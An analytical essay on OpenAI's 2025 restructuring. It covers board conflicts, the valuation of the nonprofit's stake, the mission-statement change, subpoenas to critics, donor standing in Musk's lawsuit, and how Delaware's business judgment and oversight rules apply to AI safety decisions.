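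A charity and its subsidiary often share directors, usually with little harm. If a museum owns all of its gift shop, the shop's profits belong to the museum, so the directors seldom have to choose between them. But outside investors and employees owned 74 percent of OpenAI Group at closing. Its directors also owe duties to those stockholders, so anyone who also sits on the charity's board may face a conflict.

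Public Citizen thinks the nonprofit has already lost this conflict. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, said in *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’* that there was no evidence the nonprofit had controlled the business since the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. He predicted that the Foundation would not use its powers and would vote its stock with management. Its control would then protect OpenAI's executives from other stockholders, who might otherwise hold them to account.

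In Public Citizen's September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Weissman gave examples of what he saw as the nonprofit's failure to restrain the company. One was a report that OpenAI's venture arm planned to invest in Merge Labs, a brain-implant company that Altman was helping to found. Altman would have been on both sides of that deal while sitting on the nonprofit's board. Weissman admitted that the reporting was unclear. His examples mostly show that the nonprofit did not object publicly, but its board could have restrained the company in private.

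The other stockholders also have some power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's certificate lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove at most a third of the board this way in any 12 months. Investors could use this power against a director who seemed too cautious. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against them, though, they would need about nine in ten of the remaining shares. The danger will grow if new stock dilutes the Foundation's stake.

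OpenAI rejects the claim that its board lacks independence. In its letter to Bonta, it called the nonprofit's board "majority independent" and said that since 2023 it had added directors, a whistleblower hotline and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists eight of nine voting directors as independent. Not For Private Gain replies that some of these directors have business ties to OpenAI through other companies.

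The attorneys general dealt with the overlap mainly through the Safety and Security Committee, whose chair may not sit on the company's board. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the committee was meant to have "a pretty active role" under the deal, and that much would depend on its members. LAist republished the report as *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, said the committee needed more independence.

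Not For Private Gain urged the Foundation to hire full-time staff and outside experts for the committee. OpenAI reported on the 2024 form that the nonprofit had employed one person that year, and its part-time directors would struggle to check the work of a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain also wanted the attorneys general to demand records of the committee's decisions, written when the decisions were made, so that they could see whether the committee had decided on a release based on the mission alone.

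### The price of the profit caps

Critics disagreed about whether price was the right question. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain argued that no sum could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of OpenAI. It compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The comparison fits the original plan better than the final one, under which the Foundation still chooses the company's directors.

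The EyesOnOpenAI coalition petitioned Bonta to calculate the market value of the nonprofit's assets and make OpenAI transfer that amount to independent charities, according to Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). The coalition valued the assets at up to $300 billion. That was OpenAI's whole valuation at the time, so the figure leaves nothing for investors and employees, who had capped claims of their own.

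The coalition's model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. OpenAI replied that such cases relied on a statute about health facilities, and that its own nonprofit was neither converting nor giving up control.

The Foundation's stake grew during the talks. Press reports in January 2025 put the proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated as between 9 and 19 percent of the company. In September OpenAI announced a stake of $100 billion, and the final figure was about $130 billion, or 26 percent. Microsoft, which had invested $13.8 billion, received stock worth about $135 billion, according to Common Dreams.

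These figures don't show whether the stake was a fair price for the old right to profits above the caps. Public Citizen proposed that OpenAI pay the charity at least the difference between its value without caps, then about $500 billion, and its value with them. If the company would have been worth $350 billion with caps, for example, it would owe the charity at least $150 billion.

This method probably overstates what the charity lost. Part of the increase in value would have come from OpenAI's greater ability to raise money, which the nonprofit did not own. But OpenAI could not remove the caps without the nonprofit's consent, so an independent negotiator could reasonably have asked for a share of that gain too.

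The old right is hard to price. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the caps entitled investors and employees to the first $1 trillion that OpenAI ever paid out, and the charity to everything beyond it.

- If OpenAI pays out $600 billion in total, the old right brings the charity nothing. A 26 percent stake brings it $156 billion.
- If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the old right brings the charity $9 trillion. A 26 percent stake brings it $2.6 trillion.

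If the chance of the larger outcome is 1 percent, the old right is worth $90 billion on average and the new stake about $180 billion, so the charity has done well. If the chance is 5 percent, the old right is worth $450 billion and the new stake about $278 billion, and the warrant would have to be worth at least $172 billion to make up the difference.

In 2019 OpenAI said publicly that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and employees. By 2025 Altman thought that many companies would share the market, which makes the largest payouts less likely. A fair valuation would have required choosing between these forecasts and defending the choice, as well as knowing the actual caps, how much investors could still earn under them, and how many shares the warrant would bring. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that OpenAI had published none of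 these details. The group said it would welcome the deal if the new package matched the expected value of the old one under the projections OpenAI had shown investors, but it thought this unlikely.

It also raised the concern that the warrant, which pays only after a tenfold rise in the share price, gives the Foundation a reason to prefer fast growth. The directors who decide whether to halt a release must ignore that reason, but they would know how much money a delay might cost the Foundation's programs.

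Jennings can answer that Moelis analyzed the transaction for her, but the Delaware Department of Justice did not include Moelis's figures in its announcement. Bonta relied on OpenAI's statement that the terms were fair. The price may well have been reasonable, since two offices and a professional adviser examined it, but the public cannot check it. The San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* reported that EyesOnOpenAI commended Bonta for listening to its concerns but continued to question how OpenAI had valued the assets.

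### The missing word "safely"

Altman signed the nonprofit's 2024 tax form, which dropped "safely" from its mission, on November 17, 2025, less than three weeks after the recapitalization. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every earlier form had included "safely". In her list, the word appears only on the forms for 2022 and 2023, but all the forms before those mentioned "safe AI technology", so the 2024 form is the first whose mission statement doesn't mention safety.

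Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, who wrote about the change in The Conversation, said it would now be hard to hold either board accountable for safety. But the directors' duties come from the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI amended in April 2020. Not For Private Gain's first letter quotes the amended purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This phrase already lacked the word "safely" more than five years before Altman signed the form, so the new wording brought the form into line with the certificate.

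The mission statement on the form still has some legal significance. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the Internal Revenue Service can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose and deserves its tax exemption. The state attorneys general do not decide that question. Bonta's office said so in April 2025 when it turned down a request from Musk, according to OpenAI's letter.

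The old forms might also help a court interpret the certificate. According to the notes to Not For Private Gain's first letter, Delaware courts apply the plain meaning of a certificate and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts admit such evidence more readily, to support a meaning the words could reasonably have. A lawyer could use the forms from 2016 to 2023 to argue that AGI "benefits" humanity only if it is safe. OpenAI's lawyers could cite the 2024 form in reply, but it would not help them much, because further down OpenAI writes of the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity".

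OpenAI says that its rephrased mission serves the same goal and that it still plans to pursue that goal mainly by building safe AGI. Jennings also described the mission as including the safe development of AGI. Her office and Bonta's required OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety questions, which protects safety better than the word "safely" in a mission statement on a tax form. Ebrahim's concern still applies to this rule, however, because directors have to decide how much risk the mission permits. An explicit commitment to safety would have given a court a clearer test.

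### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

While the attorneys general were still reviewing the deal, OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from some nonprofits that opposed the deal. In early August 2025 OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode, an AI safety group, and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally (Krietzberg 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Calvin had signed Not For Private Gain's letters. A sheriff's deputy came to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

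*OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an account saying that OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and for Encode's communications with Musk and with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Calvin said there were no such documents. In October he publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation.

At least seven nonprofits have disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI, according to the press report *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. They include the San Francisco Foundation and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which were leading members of the two campaigns against OpenAI's plan. Lawyers from Legal Advocates helped write Not For Private Gain's letters.

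Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to silence anyone. According to The Decoder, he said publicly that Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to learn about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that it was normal for a sheriff to deliver a subpoena. OpenAI had already claimed in its May letter to Bonta that Musk and other rivals were sponsoring a false account of the company.

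Kwon's explanation is plausible for Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. A company fighting a competitor in court has a legitimate interest in knowing whether he funds the groups that support him. The explanation is less convincing for the other nonprofits, unless OpenAI had some sign of a link to Musk beyond their similar arguments about charitable assets. Many of the subpoenas also appear to have asked for more than information about Musk's involvement or funding.

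Whatever OpenAI intended, a small charity has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena and may hesitate to criticize the company again. That could reduce the information reaching Jennings and Bonta, who have relied partly on petitions and letters from such groups. EyesOnOpenAI still asked Bonta to revisit the deal in May 2026, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

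## The case for letting donors and founders sue

EyesOnOpenAI could ask Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, but it probably could not have sued the company. Under the traditional American rule, only a state attorney general can sue to enforce a charity's purpose. Critics of that rule usually want to extend the right to donors first, because donors paid for the charity's work and know what its leaders told them.

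Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI about $38 million, is the best-known donor to have sued. He filed in federal court in August 2024 and lost at trial in 2026, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had accepted before the trial that a donor in his position could sue.

### Why attorneys general may not be enough

Traynor (1964), in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, set out the main reasons for letting people other than the attorney general sue. Since 1914 the college had trained osteopaths, doctors who emphasize muscles and bones. In 1961 most of its 26 trustees voted for changes that would turn it into a conventional medical school, and three trustees sued to stop the changes. California's attorney general had decided that the change would not harm the public interest, and he argued that only he could sue.

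The California Supreme Court ruled for the three trustees. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that the attorney general had applied the wrong test. A college that raised money to train osteopaths must spend it on training osteopaths, even if other doctors would serve the public just as well. Traynor added that an attorney general might not learn of wrongdoing inside a charity, or might not understand it well enough to see its effects, and that other duties might discourage him from suing unless the harm is serious.

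Musk's lawsuit supports the point about information. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman sent a similar assurance through an intermediary. Two months later Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A "b-corp" here means a for-profit company with a public purpose. Musk's lawyers obtained the notes through the lawsuit, and Gonzalez Rogers (2026) quoted them at length in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

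The lawsuit also uncovered a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote of OpenAI's commercial plans, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" An attorney general can also demand such documents, but a donor who received the assurances has a better idea of what to look for.

Donors can also pursue a case after the state has settled. Bonta promised in October 2025 not to oppose the recapitalization in court, but Musk had made no such promise, and his case continued. A New York appeals court decided a similar conflict in 2001, in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*. R. Brinkley Smithers had pledged $10 million to a Manhattan hospital for an alcoholism treatment center. After he died, the hospital decided to sell the center's building. The state attorney general reached a settlement with the hospital, but Smithers's widow thought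 it too weak and sued on behalf of his estate. The court let her proceed, reasoning that a donor is better placed than the attorney general to watch over a gift.

Smithers had agreed on specific terms with the hospital, so the decision is less helpful to people who give to a charity's general funds. Courts in other states also do not have to follow it.

### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

California's Corporations Code section 5142 makes several exceptions to the traditional rule. The table shows how its categories apply to OpenAI's nonprofit.

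| Who may sue under section 5142 | Position at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The charity, or a member suing in its name | Under the 2017 bylaws, the directors are the only members |
| An officer or director | Any current officer or director |
| Someone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets | Musk gave up any claim to a reversionary interest; the parties disputed whether he had a contractual one |
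| The attorney general | Bonta |
| Someone with the attorney general's permission (a relator) | Musk applied for permission and did not get it |

A reversionary interest is a right to get a gift back if the charity breaks its terms. For example, a family might give a town land for a library on condition that the land returns to the family if the library closes. The family could sue to enforce the condition because it still has a stake in the land.

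Directors are usually best placed to sue because they see the charity's records and attend its meetings, but the other directors could vote a dissenter off the board. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that a director who loses the seat after suing may continue the case, according to Justia's *Turner v. Victoria*. This protection would be valuable at OpenAI, where the directors elect one another.

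It does not help someone who leaves before suing. Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018, and Shivon Zilis, who joined his suit, left in March 2023. They tried to sue in OpenAI's name as former members, but Gonzalez Rogers ruled that they had no standing to do so.

Courts can also hear a suit from someone with a "special interest" in a charity, even if no statute mentions that person. Lawyers disagree about whether donors qualify. Much of the argument concerns the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow. The second edition, from 1959, let people with a special interest sue but expressly excluded the settlor, the person who creates a trust by putting property into it. The third edition, from 2012, lists the settlor among those who may sue and treats every settlor as having a special interest in the trust's purpose.

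Since 2000, the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that states can adopt, has likewise allowed the settlor of a charitable trust to sue to enforce the trust. Neither California nor Delaware has adopted the code, so Musk could not rely on it directly.

California courts had already allowed some donors to sue. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. If the university broke the gift's conditions, the money was to go to another medical school. The donor claimed that the university had failed to appoint a qualified professor, and a state appeals court allowed the donor to sue.

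In its motion to end Musk's suit without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that the donor in that case could sue only because the contract would take the gift away if the university broke its terms. Judge Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the money would have gone to another school and never back to the donor, so on her reading a donor can sue without the prospect of getting the money back. Her reading fits the facts better, although the contract still gave that donor much clearer rights than Musk had.

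### Musk's gifts and his legal theory

Musk's gifts included payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. He kept paying the rent for more than two years after he left the board. He also gave OpenAI four Tesla cars, which went as bonuses to employees he had chosen, according to OpenAI.

All of Musk's cash gifts reached OpenAI through intermediaries. At first OpenAI did not have its own tax exemption, so he gave through YC.org, a charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor, meaning it accepted tax-deductible gifts and passed the money on to OpenAI. Later he used donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity.

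A donor-advised fund lets someone take a tax deduction now and choose the charities later. A couple could put $100,000 into a fund in December, deduct it from that year's income, and recommend the following June that the fund send $20,000 to an animal shelter. The fund owns the money as soon as the couple hands it over and has no legal duty to follow their advice. Funds usually follow it anyway, and neither side in Musk's case could identify a time when an intermediary had failed to pass his money to OpenAI.

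Musk and his AI company, xAI, eventually brought 26 claims. Of the claims due to be tried first, four against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman remained in January 2026:

- **Breach of charitable trust.** They had used his gifts for purposes other than those for which he gave them.
- **Fraud.** Altman and Brockman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit while planning something else.
- **Constructive fraud.** They had misled him while owing him a special duty of honesty, which he said arose from the charitable trust.
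- **Unjust enrichment.** They had unfairly kept a benefit that he had provided.

The first claim is the only one that directly enforces a charity's purpose. It depended on whether Musk had made an outright gift or a gift in trust. Under the Third Restatement, someone who sends a hospital $1,000 with no instructions makes an outright gift, which the hospital can spend on anything within its general purposes. Someone who gives the $1,000 to support medical research creates a trust, because the money then has its own specific purpose.

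Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, meaning that anyone could use and modify it. OpenAI replied that these commitments came from its own founding documents. On that view, they applied to every dollar it received and did not turn Musk's money into a separate trust.

OpenAI does not dispute that a charity must keep to its purpose, but argues that the attorney general should enforce it, because a donor who gave money for the charity's general use has no more right to sue than anyone else. The weakness of this argument is that a founder's conditions will often match the founding documents, which the founder helped to write. If matching conditions never give a donor the right to sue, someone who gives to a charity with a narrow purpose has less protection than someone who gives to a large hospital for one kind of research.

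### Three rulings before the trial

Gonzalez Rogers first considered these arguments in March 2025, when Musk asked her for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stop the conversion until the trial. The US District Court, Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) described this as an extraordinary remedy, for which Musk had to show that he was likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm. He did not show this. She called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made him legally binding promises.

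She ruled that Musk had standing to sue as a settlor "given the modern trend in that direction", but only for the purposes of the motion before her. His standing therefore depended on his claim that a trust existed. If one did, she found, the balance of harm "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). She offered an early trial on the main claims.

Some observers treated the order as a victory for Musk. Local News Matters quoted Joe Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, who read it to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, Lovely went further and argued that the judge would have granted the injunction if Musk had clearly had standing. That is a reasonable reading of her remark about harm, but she had not yet decided whether a trust existed, which was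 the hardest part of Musk's case.

Her second ruling, on May 1, 2025, decided motions by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss the claims. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed Musk's claim that his emails with the defendants formed an express contract, but allowed the claims for implied contract, fraud and breach of charitable trust to proceed. She also dismissed his false advertising claim, partly because he had helped write the public statements that he said had misled him.

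The third ruling, on January 15, 2026, sent the case to a jury. OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Gonzalez Rogers refused because she thought the evidence left real doubt about whether Musk had attached his two conditions. She reached firmer conclusions on three points about standing.

First, she held that Musk could sue both as a settlor and as someone with a special interest. California's Supreme Court had made the Second Restatement part of state law in *Holt*, and she noted that later California courts had looked to the third edition as its updated version. OpenAI answered that no California court had adopted the third edition's change letting settlors sue. This is probably OpenAI's best legal argument, because *Holt* concerned trustees, mentioned donors' interests only in passing, and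 adopted a text that excluded settlors. California's courts could still decide the question differently, since a federal judge's view of state law does not bind them.

Second, she held that Musk had not lost his standing by using intermediaries. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a federal appeals court refused to let a donor sue his donor-advised fund over its fees. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because Pinkert had no right to advise how the fund paid its fees, while Musk had a right to advise where his money went and had used it to send money to OpenAI. She also worried that a ruling for OpenAI would greatly weaken the enforcement of many charitable trusts.

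The concern is sound, since many donors use these funds. But her ruling did not fully answer OpenAI's argument that if the funds and YC.org owned the money when they gave it to OpenAI, they were the settlors and only they could have attached conditions. She treated Musk as the settlor because he had directed the gifts, without explaining how he could attach conditions to money he no longer owned.

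Third, she held that section 5142 applied to OpenAI even though it is a Delaware corporation. OpenAI had said that no court had ever applied the section to an out-of-state corporation. But its charitable assets, its headquarters and most of its activities were in California, and so were the alleged breaches. The ruling supports the claim by Bonta's office that it can apply some of the state's charity laws to organizations formed elsewhere.

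### Objections to donor suits

The oldest objection is that charities would spend their money on lawyers. Traynor answered it for suits by trustees, noting that trustees are few and already have a duty to manage the charity. His answer doesn't work as well for donors. A food bank may have 5,000 of them, and some will dislike any decision to close a branch or sell a warehouse. A rule for donors would therefore need to exclude small or casual complaints.

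Another worry is that business rivals will pose as disappointed donors. OpenAI called Musk a "frustrated commercial competitor" in its motion, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quoted its description of the suit as part of a "pattern of harassment". The first order Musk and xAI requested in their injunction motion was unrelated to charity and would have barred OpenAI and Microsoft from discouraging investors from funding competitors such as xAI. They submitted three news articles as evidence of this practice. Gonzalez Rogers gave the articles little weight and noted that xAI had raised more than $11 billion.

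A plaintiff's bad motive doesn't make a claim false. Local News Matters reported that the judge separated Musk's motives from the public's interest in whether OpenAI was keeping to its charitable purpose. She also postponed the competition claims so that the core claims could go to trial first. A rival may be one of the few people willing to pay for a case against a company as rich as OpenAI. But the suit also burdened others, such as the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed.

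Some opponents fear that donors would control charities long after giving their money. Musk's own conditions are an example. OpenAI's founding certificate committed it to open-sourcing its technology only "when applicable", which left room for judgment. If a future model could help people make weapons, OpenAI's directors might think that publishing it would endanger the public. A donor with an enforceable right to open-source technology could still ask a court to order publication, enforcing the terms of the gift against the directors' view of the mission.

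Supporters of donor suits can answer that a donor may enforce only the conditions the charity accepted, and that courts can sometimes change a charity's purpose when circumstances change. These rules would protect most charities from unreasonable donors, but they would help an AI laboratory less because it may have only days to decide whether to release a model.

Another objection is that donors could protect themselves. Lovely noted that no contract or gift agreement recorded any restrictions on Musk's money. A family giving $5,000 to a local charity can't be expected to hire a lawyer, but Musk gave millions every quarter and sat on the board. He could easily have written a one-page agreement requiring OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. His failure to do so is a good reason to doubt his claim, but a weaker reason to deny a hearing to donors who can prove what they agreed to.

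### Ways to widen the right to sue

California has a compromise in the relator suit, which a private person brings with the attorney general's permission. That person usually pays for the case, and the attorney general can refuse permission to people who seem to want publicity or a commercial advantage. But an attorney general who does not want to sue may not want anyone else to sue either. In November 2024 Musk named Attorney General Bonta as a defendant in his suit because Bonta had not responded to Musk's efforts to add him as a plaintiff. Bonta's office later refused Musk permission to sue as a relator.

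England avoids this problem. Under the Charities Act 2011, people with an interest in a charity can ask the Charity Commission, the national regulator, for permission to take the charity to court, and if the commission refuses, they can ask a judge. A similar rule in California would have let Musk challenge the refusal without first proving that he was the settlor of a trust.

Legislatures could instead give donors their own right to sue, as the Uniform Trust Code does for settlors. They could limit the right to donors who gave more than a certain amount under written terms, and make it expire some years after the gift. A $1 million threshold would include Musk and exclude nearly all of the food bank's donors. But requiring written terms would probably exclude Musk unless his emails counted. Legislatures would also have to decide whether gifts through donor-advised funds qualify.

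Section 5142 already contains two safeguards that could apply to a wider right to sue. The attorney general must receive notice of a private suit and may join it, so a donor cannot quietly settle a case on terms that hurt the public. The section also bars a court from canceling a contract if one of the parties paid in good faith without knowing about the charitable restriction, as FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* sets out. Investors would therefore face less risk from an old donor's complaint.

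An attorney general could also create a private right to sue without new legislation by writing it into a settlement. An agreement like the one with OpenAI could allow a named nonprofit to go to court if the company failed to give notice of a change of control. This would avoid the argument over who counts as a donor. It would also let an organization with no competing business enforce the agreement, although the attorney general would have to choose one willing to sue and able to afford it.

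## The case for leaving mission and safety decisions to directors

A wider right to sue would require judges to resolve more disputes about OpenAI's mission. Defenders of traditional corporate law think judges are badly placed to do this. They would let directors decide whether a model is safe enough to release and how best to serve the mission. A court would step in only if the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or failed to inform themselves. Delaware's courts already treat ordinary business decisions this way.

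### Why judges leave decisions to directors

Directors have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows what millions of people will do with it. Suppose each new model carries a 2 percent chance of serious harm, and the directors reasonably think the benefits justify the risk. If they release 50 such models, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will cause serious harm. The lawsuit will be about that model, and a judge who knows how it turned out may find the warnings clearer than they were at the time.

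The technical questions are difficult too. To find that the directors chose wrongly, a judge would have to decide whether the tests measured the right dangers, whether the safeguards should have held, and whether another month of testing would have found anything more. Experts for the two sides would disagree. OpenAI's mission is little help to a judge, because benefiting all of humanity could be a reason to release a model that helps doctors or to hold it back if it also helps criminals.

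Defenders of deference also worry about how the fear of lawsuits would affect directors. *The Delaware Way*, a public guide by the State of Delaware to its corporate law, argues that sensible stockholders would not want directors to avoid worthwhile risks because a court might later call a bad result careless. This argument is weaker for an AI laboratory, since the public might welcome cautious directors. But directors who fear liability may protect themselves in other ways, such as by discouraging employees from putting safety concerns in writing, because a written warning can become evidence.

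The worry about lawsuits by business rivals applies here too. In April 2026 OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in his efforts to block its restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

Deference to directors does not protect the company. People injured by a product can still sue the company, and Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face incident does not depend on showing that OpenAI's directors used bad judgment. Defenders of deference argue only that courts should not use directors' duties to supervise safety.

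### OpenAI's account of its board

OpenAI made its own case for trusting its board in a May 2025 letter to Bonta. Its lawyers described the board as informed, independent and faithful to the mission. Those qualities matter under the business judgment rule, the presumption that keeps courts from reviewing the merits of directors' decisions, though the lawyers did not mention the rule.

They wrote that the board had spent a year considering whether and how to reorganize, and had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after "serious deliberation". They also wrote that the board had obtained an independent valuation before the nonprofit moved assets into the capped-profit company in 2019. They attributed the need for money to rising computing requirements. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

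OpenAI also listed the experience of eight independent directors, including former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, retired general and former National Security Agency head Paul Nakasone, and former Gates Foundation head Sue Desmond-Hellmann. Directors like these are well qualified to judge a complicated financial deal. But OpenAI described only Zico Kolter's research as focusing on AI safety, so the other directors depend on employees for many questions about models, much as a judge depends on expert witnesses.

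Directors have some advantages over a judge. They can question the engineers, ask for another test, and change their minds the following week if new results arrive. A judge usually rules once, months or years later, on evidence that opposing lawyers have selected.

### How the business judgment rule works

Delaware's corporation law puts each corporation's board in charge of its business, unless the law itself or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise (Delaware Code's *Board of directors*). The business judgment rule follows from that choice. Suppose the directors of a bakery chain open 20 shops in airports and lose $30 million. A stockholder who sues them will not get far by proving that airports were a bad idea. The court will presume that the directors acted properly unless the stockholder can show one of the following:

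- most of them had a conflicting interest in the decision;
- they failed to inform themselves with due care;
- they did not act in good faith.

If the stockholder shows none of these, the directors win unless the decision was so extreme that no rational person could have made it.

Directors breach their duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, which is much worse than making an ordinary mistake. Courts look at how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. Directors need to see only the information that is material to the decision. The airport directors would risk being found grossly negligent if they had approved the plan in ten minutes without seeing the rents.

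Even then, directors might pay nothing, because section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company's charter free them from personal liability for money damages for breaching the duty of care. The charter cannot do so for breaches of the duty of loyalty, so plaintiffs try hard to show disloyalty or bad faith.

The duty of loyalty covers more than self-dealing. The State of Delaware explains that it begins with keeping the corporation within its charter, and that directors may not break the law to make a profit. A board that knowingly released a model in violation of a safety statute could not use the revenue as a defense.

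If most of the directors have a conflict, the presumption disappears and the court applies a much stricter test called entire fairness. The directors must then prove that both the price and the process were fair. Suppose three of the bakery's five directors own a flour mill, and the bakery buys it for $40 million. The court will examine the merits of the deal, which the business judgment rule normally prevents. It will ask who proposed the deal, who negotiated for the bakery, what the other two directors knew and whether the mill was worth $40 million.

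### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Delaware has since made it easier for companies to avoid the fairness test. Senate Bill 21, enacted on March 25, 2025, amended section 144 of the state's corporation law, which covers conflicted transactions. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), the state acted partly to keep companies from moving elsewhere after court decisions their leaders disliked. One of those decisions, *In re Match Group*, had extended fairness review of deals between a company and its controlling stockholder.

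Delaware courts used to apply the business judgment rule to a deal with a controlling stockholder only if an independent committee and a majority of the other stockholders both approved it. Under SB 21, either approval is enough unless the deal would take the company private, as Troutman's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains. If a committee approves the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, a court can neither award damages over it nor block it on fairness grounds.

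Legal academics objected that the legislature could not take away the fairness powers of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, because the state constitution protects them. Thomas Drew Rutledge, a stockholder in Clearway Energy, raised this objection in a suit over Clearway's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling stockholder (Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*). On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendments. It also let them apply to earlier transactions, except in suits already pending on February 17, 2025.

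The OpenAI Foundation probably counts as a controlling stockholder, because it chooses OpenAI Group's directors. If OpenAI Group wanted to buy back $10 billion of the Foundation's stock, a committee of disinterested company directors could approve the price, and the other stockholders could then do little to challenge it. OpenAI might struggle to form that committee, though, since most of the company's directors also sat on the Foundation's board at closing and so have a duty to the seller.

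The amendments should have less effect on the attorneys general, because a claim that the Foundation's directors misused charitable property rests on a different body of law from the rules on what stockholders can challenge. The amendments also have little to do with most safety decisions, because releasing a model is not a deal with a director or controlling stockholder.

### The duty to oversee legal and safety risks

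The business judgment rule protects a board's decisions, but a board can also do damage by never discussing a problem. Delaware courts address this with a duty of oversight, which they developed in four main cases.

The first case concerned Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after the federal government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Stockholders sued the directors, and in 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the company promised better compliance and the directors paid nothing. He thought the directors had probably met their duties. But he wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that would alert it to violations of the law.

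The Delaware Supreme Court adopted that duty ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions as anti-money-laundering law required. Two stockholders sued fifteen present and former directors, and the court upheld the dismissal of their suit. According to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*, the bank already had policies for these reports, and an employee had failed to follow them.

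After *Stone*, a plaintiff must show either that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system or that they had one and deliberately ignored it. Either way, the directors must have known that they were failing in their duty. This makes the claim very hard to win, but a successful claim establishes a breach of loyalty, so the charter cannot exempt the directors from paying damages.

The stockholders of Blue Bell Creameries, a large ice cream maker, did better. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people and brought the company close to bankruptcy, as Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019) recounts. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously allowed the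 stockholders' suit to go ahead. The directors argued that government inspectors already checked Blue Bell's factories. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court answered that complying with regulations did not show that the board itself had any system for monitoring safety.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two of its 737 MAX airplanes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, found that none of the board's five standing committees was responsible for airplane safety. The board's first call about the October crash was optional for directors. In February 2019 the board resolved to delay any investigation until the regulators had finished, and the second crash followed within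 weeks.

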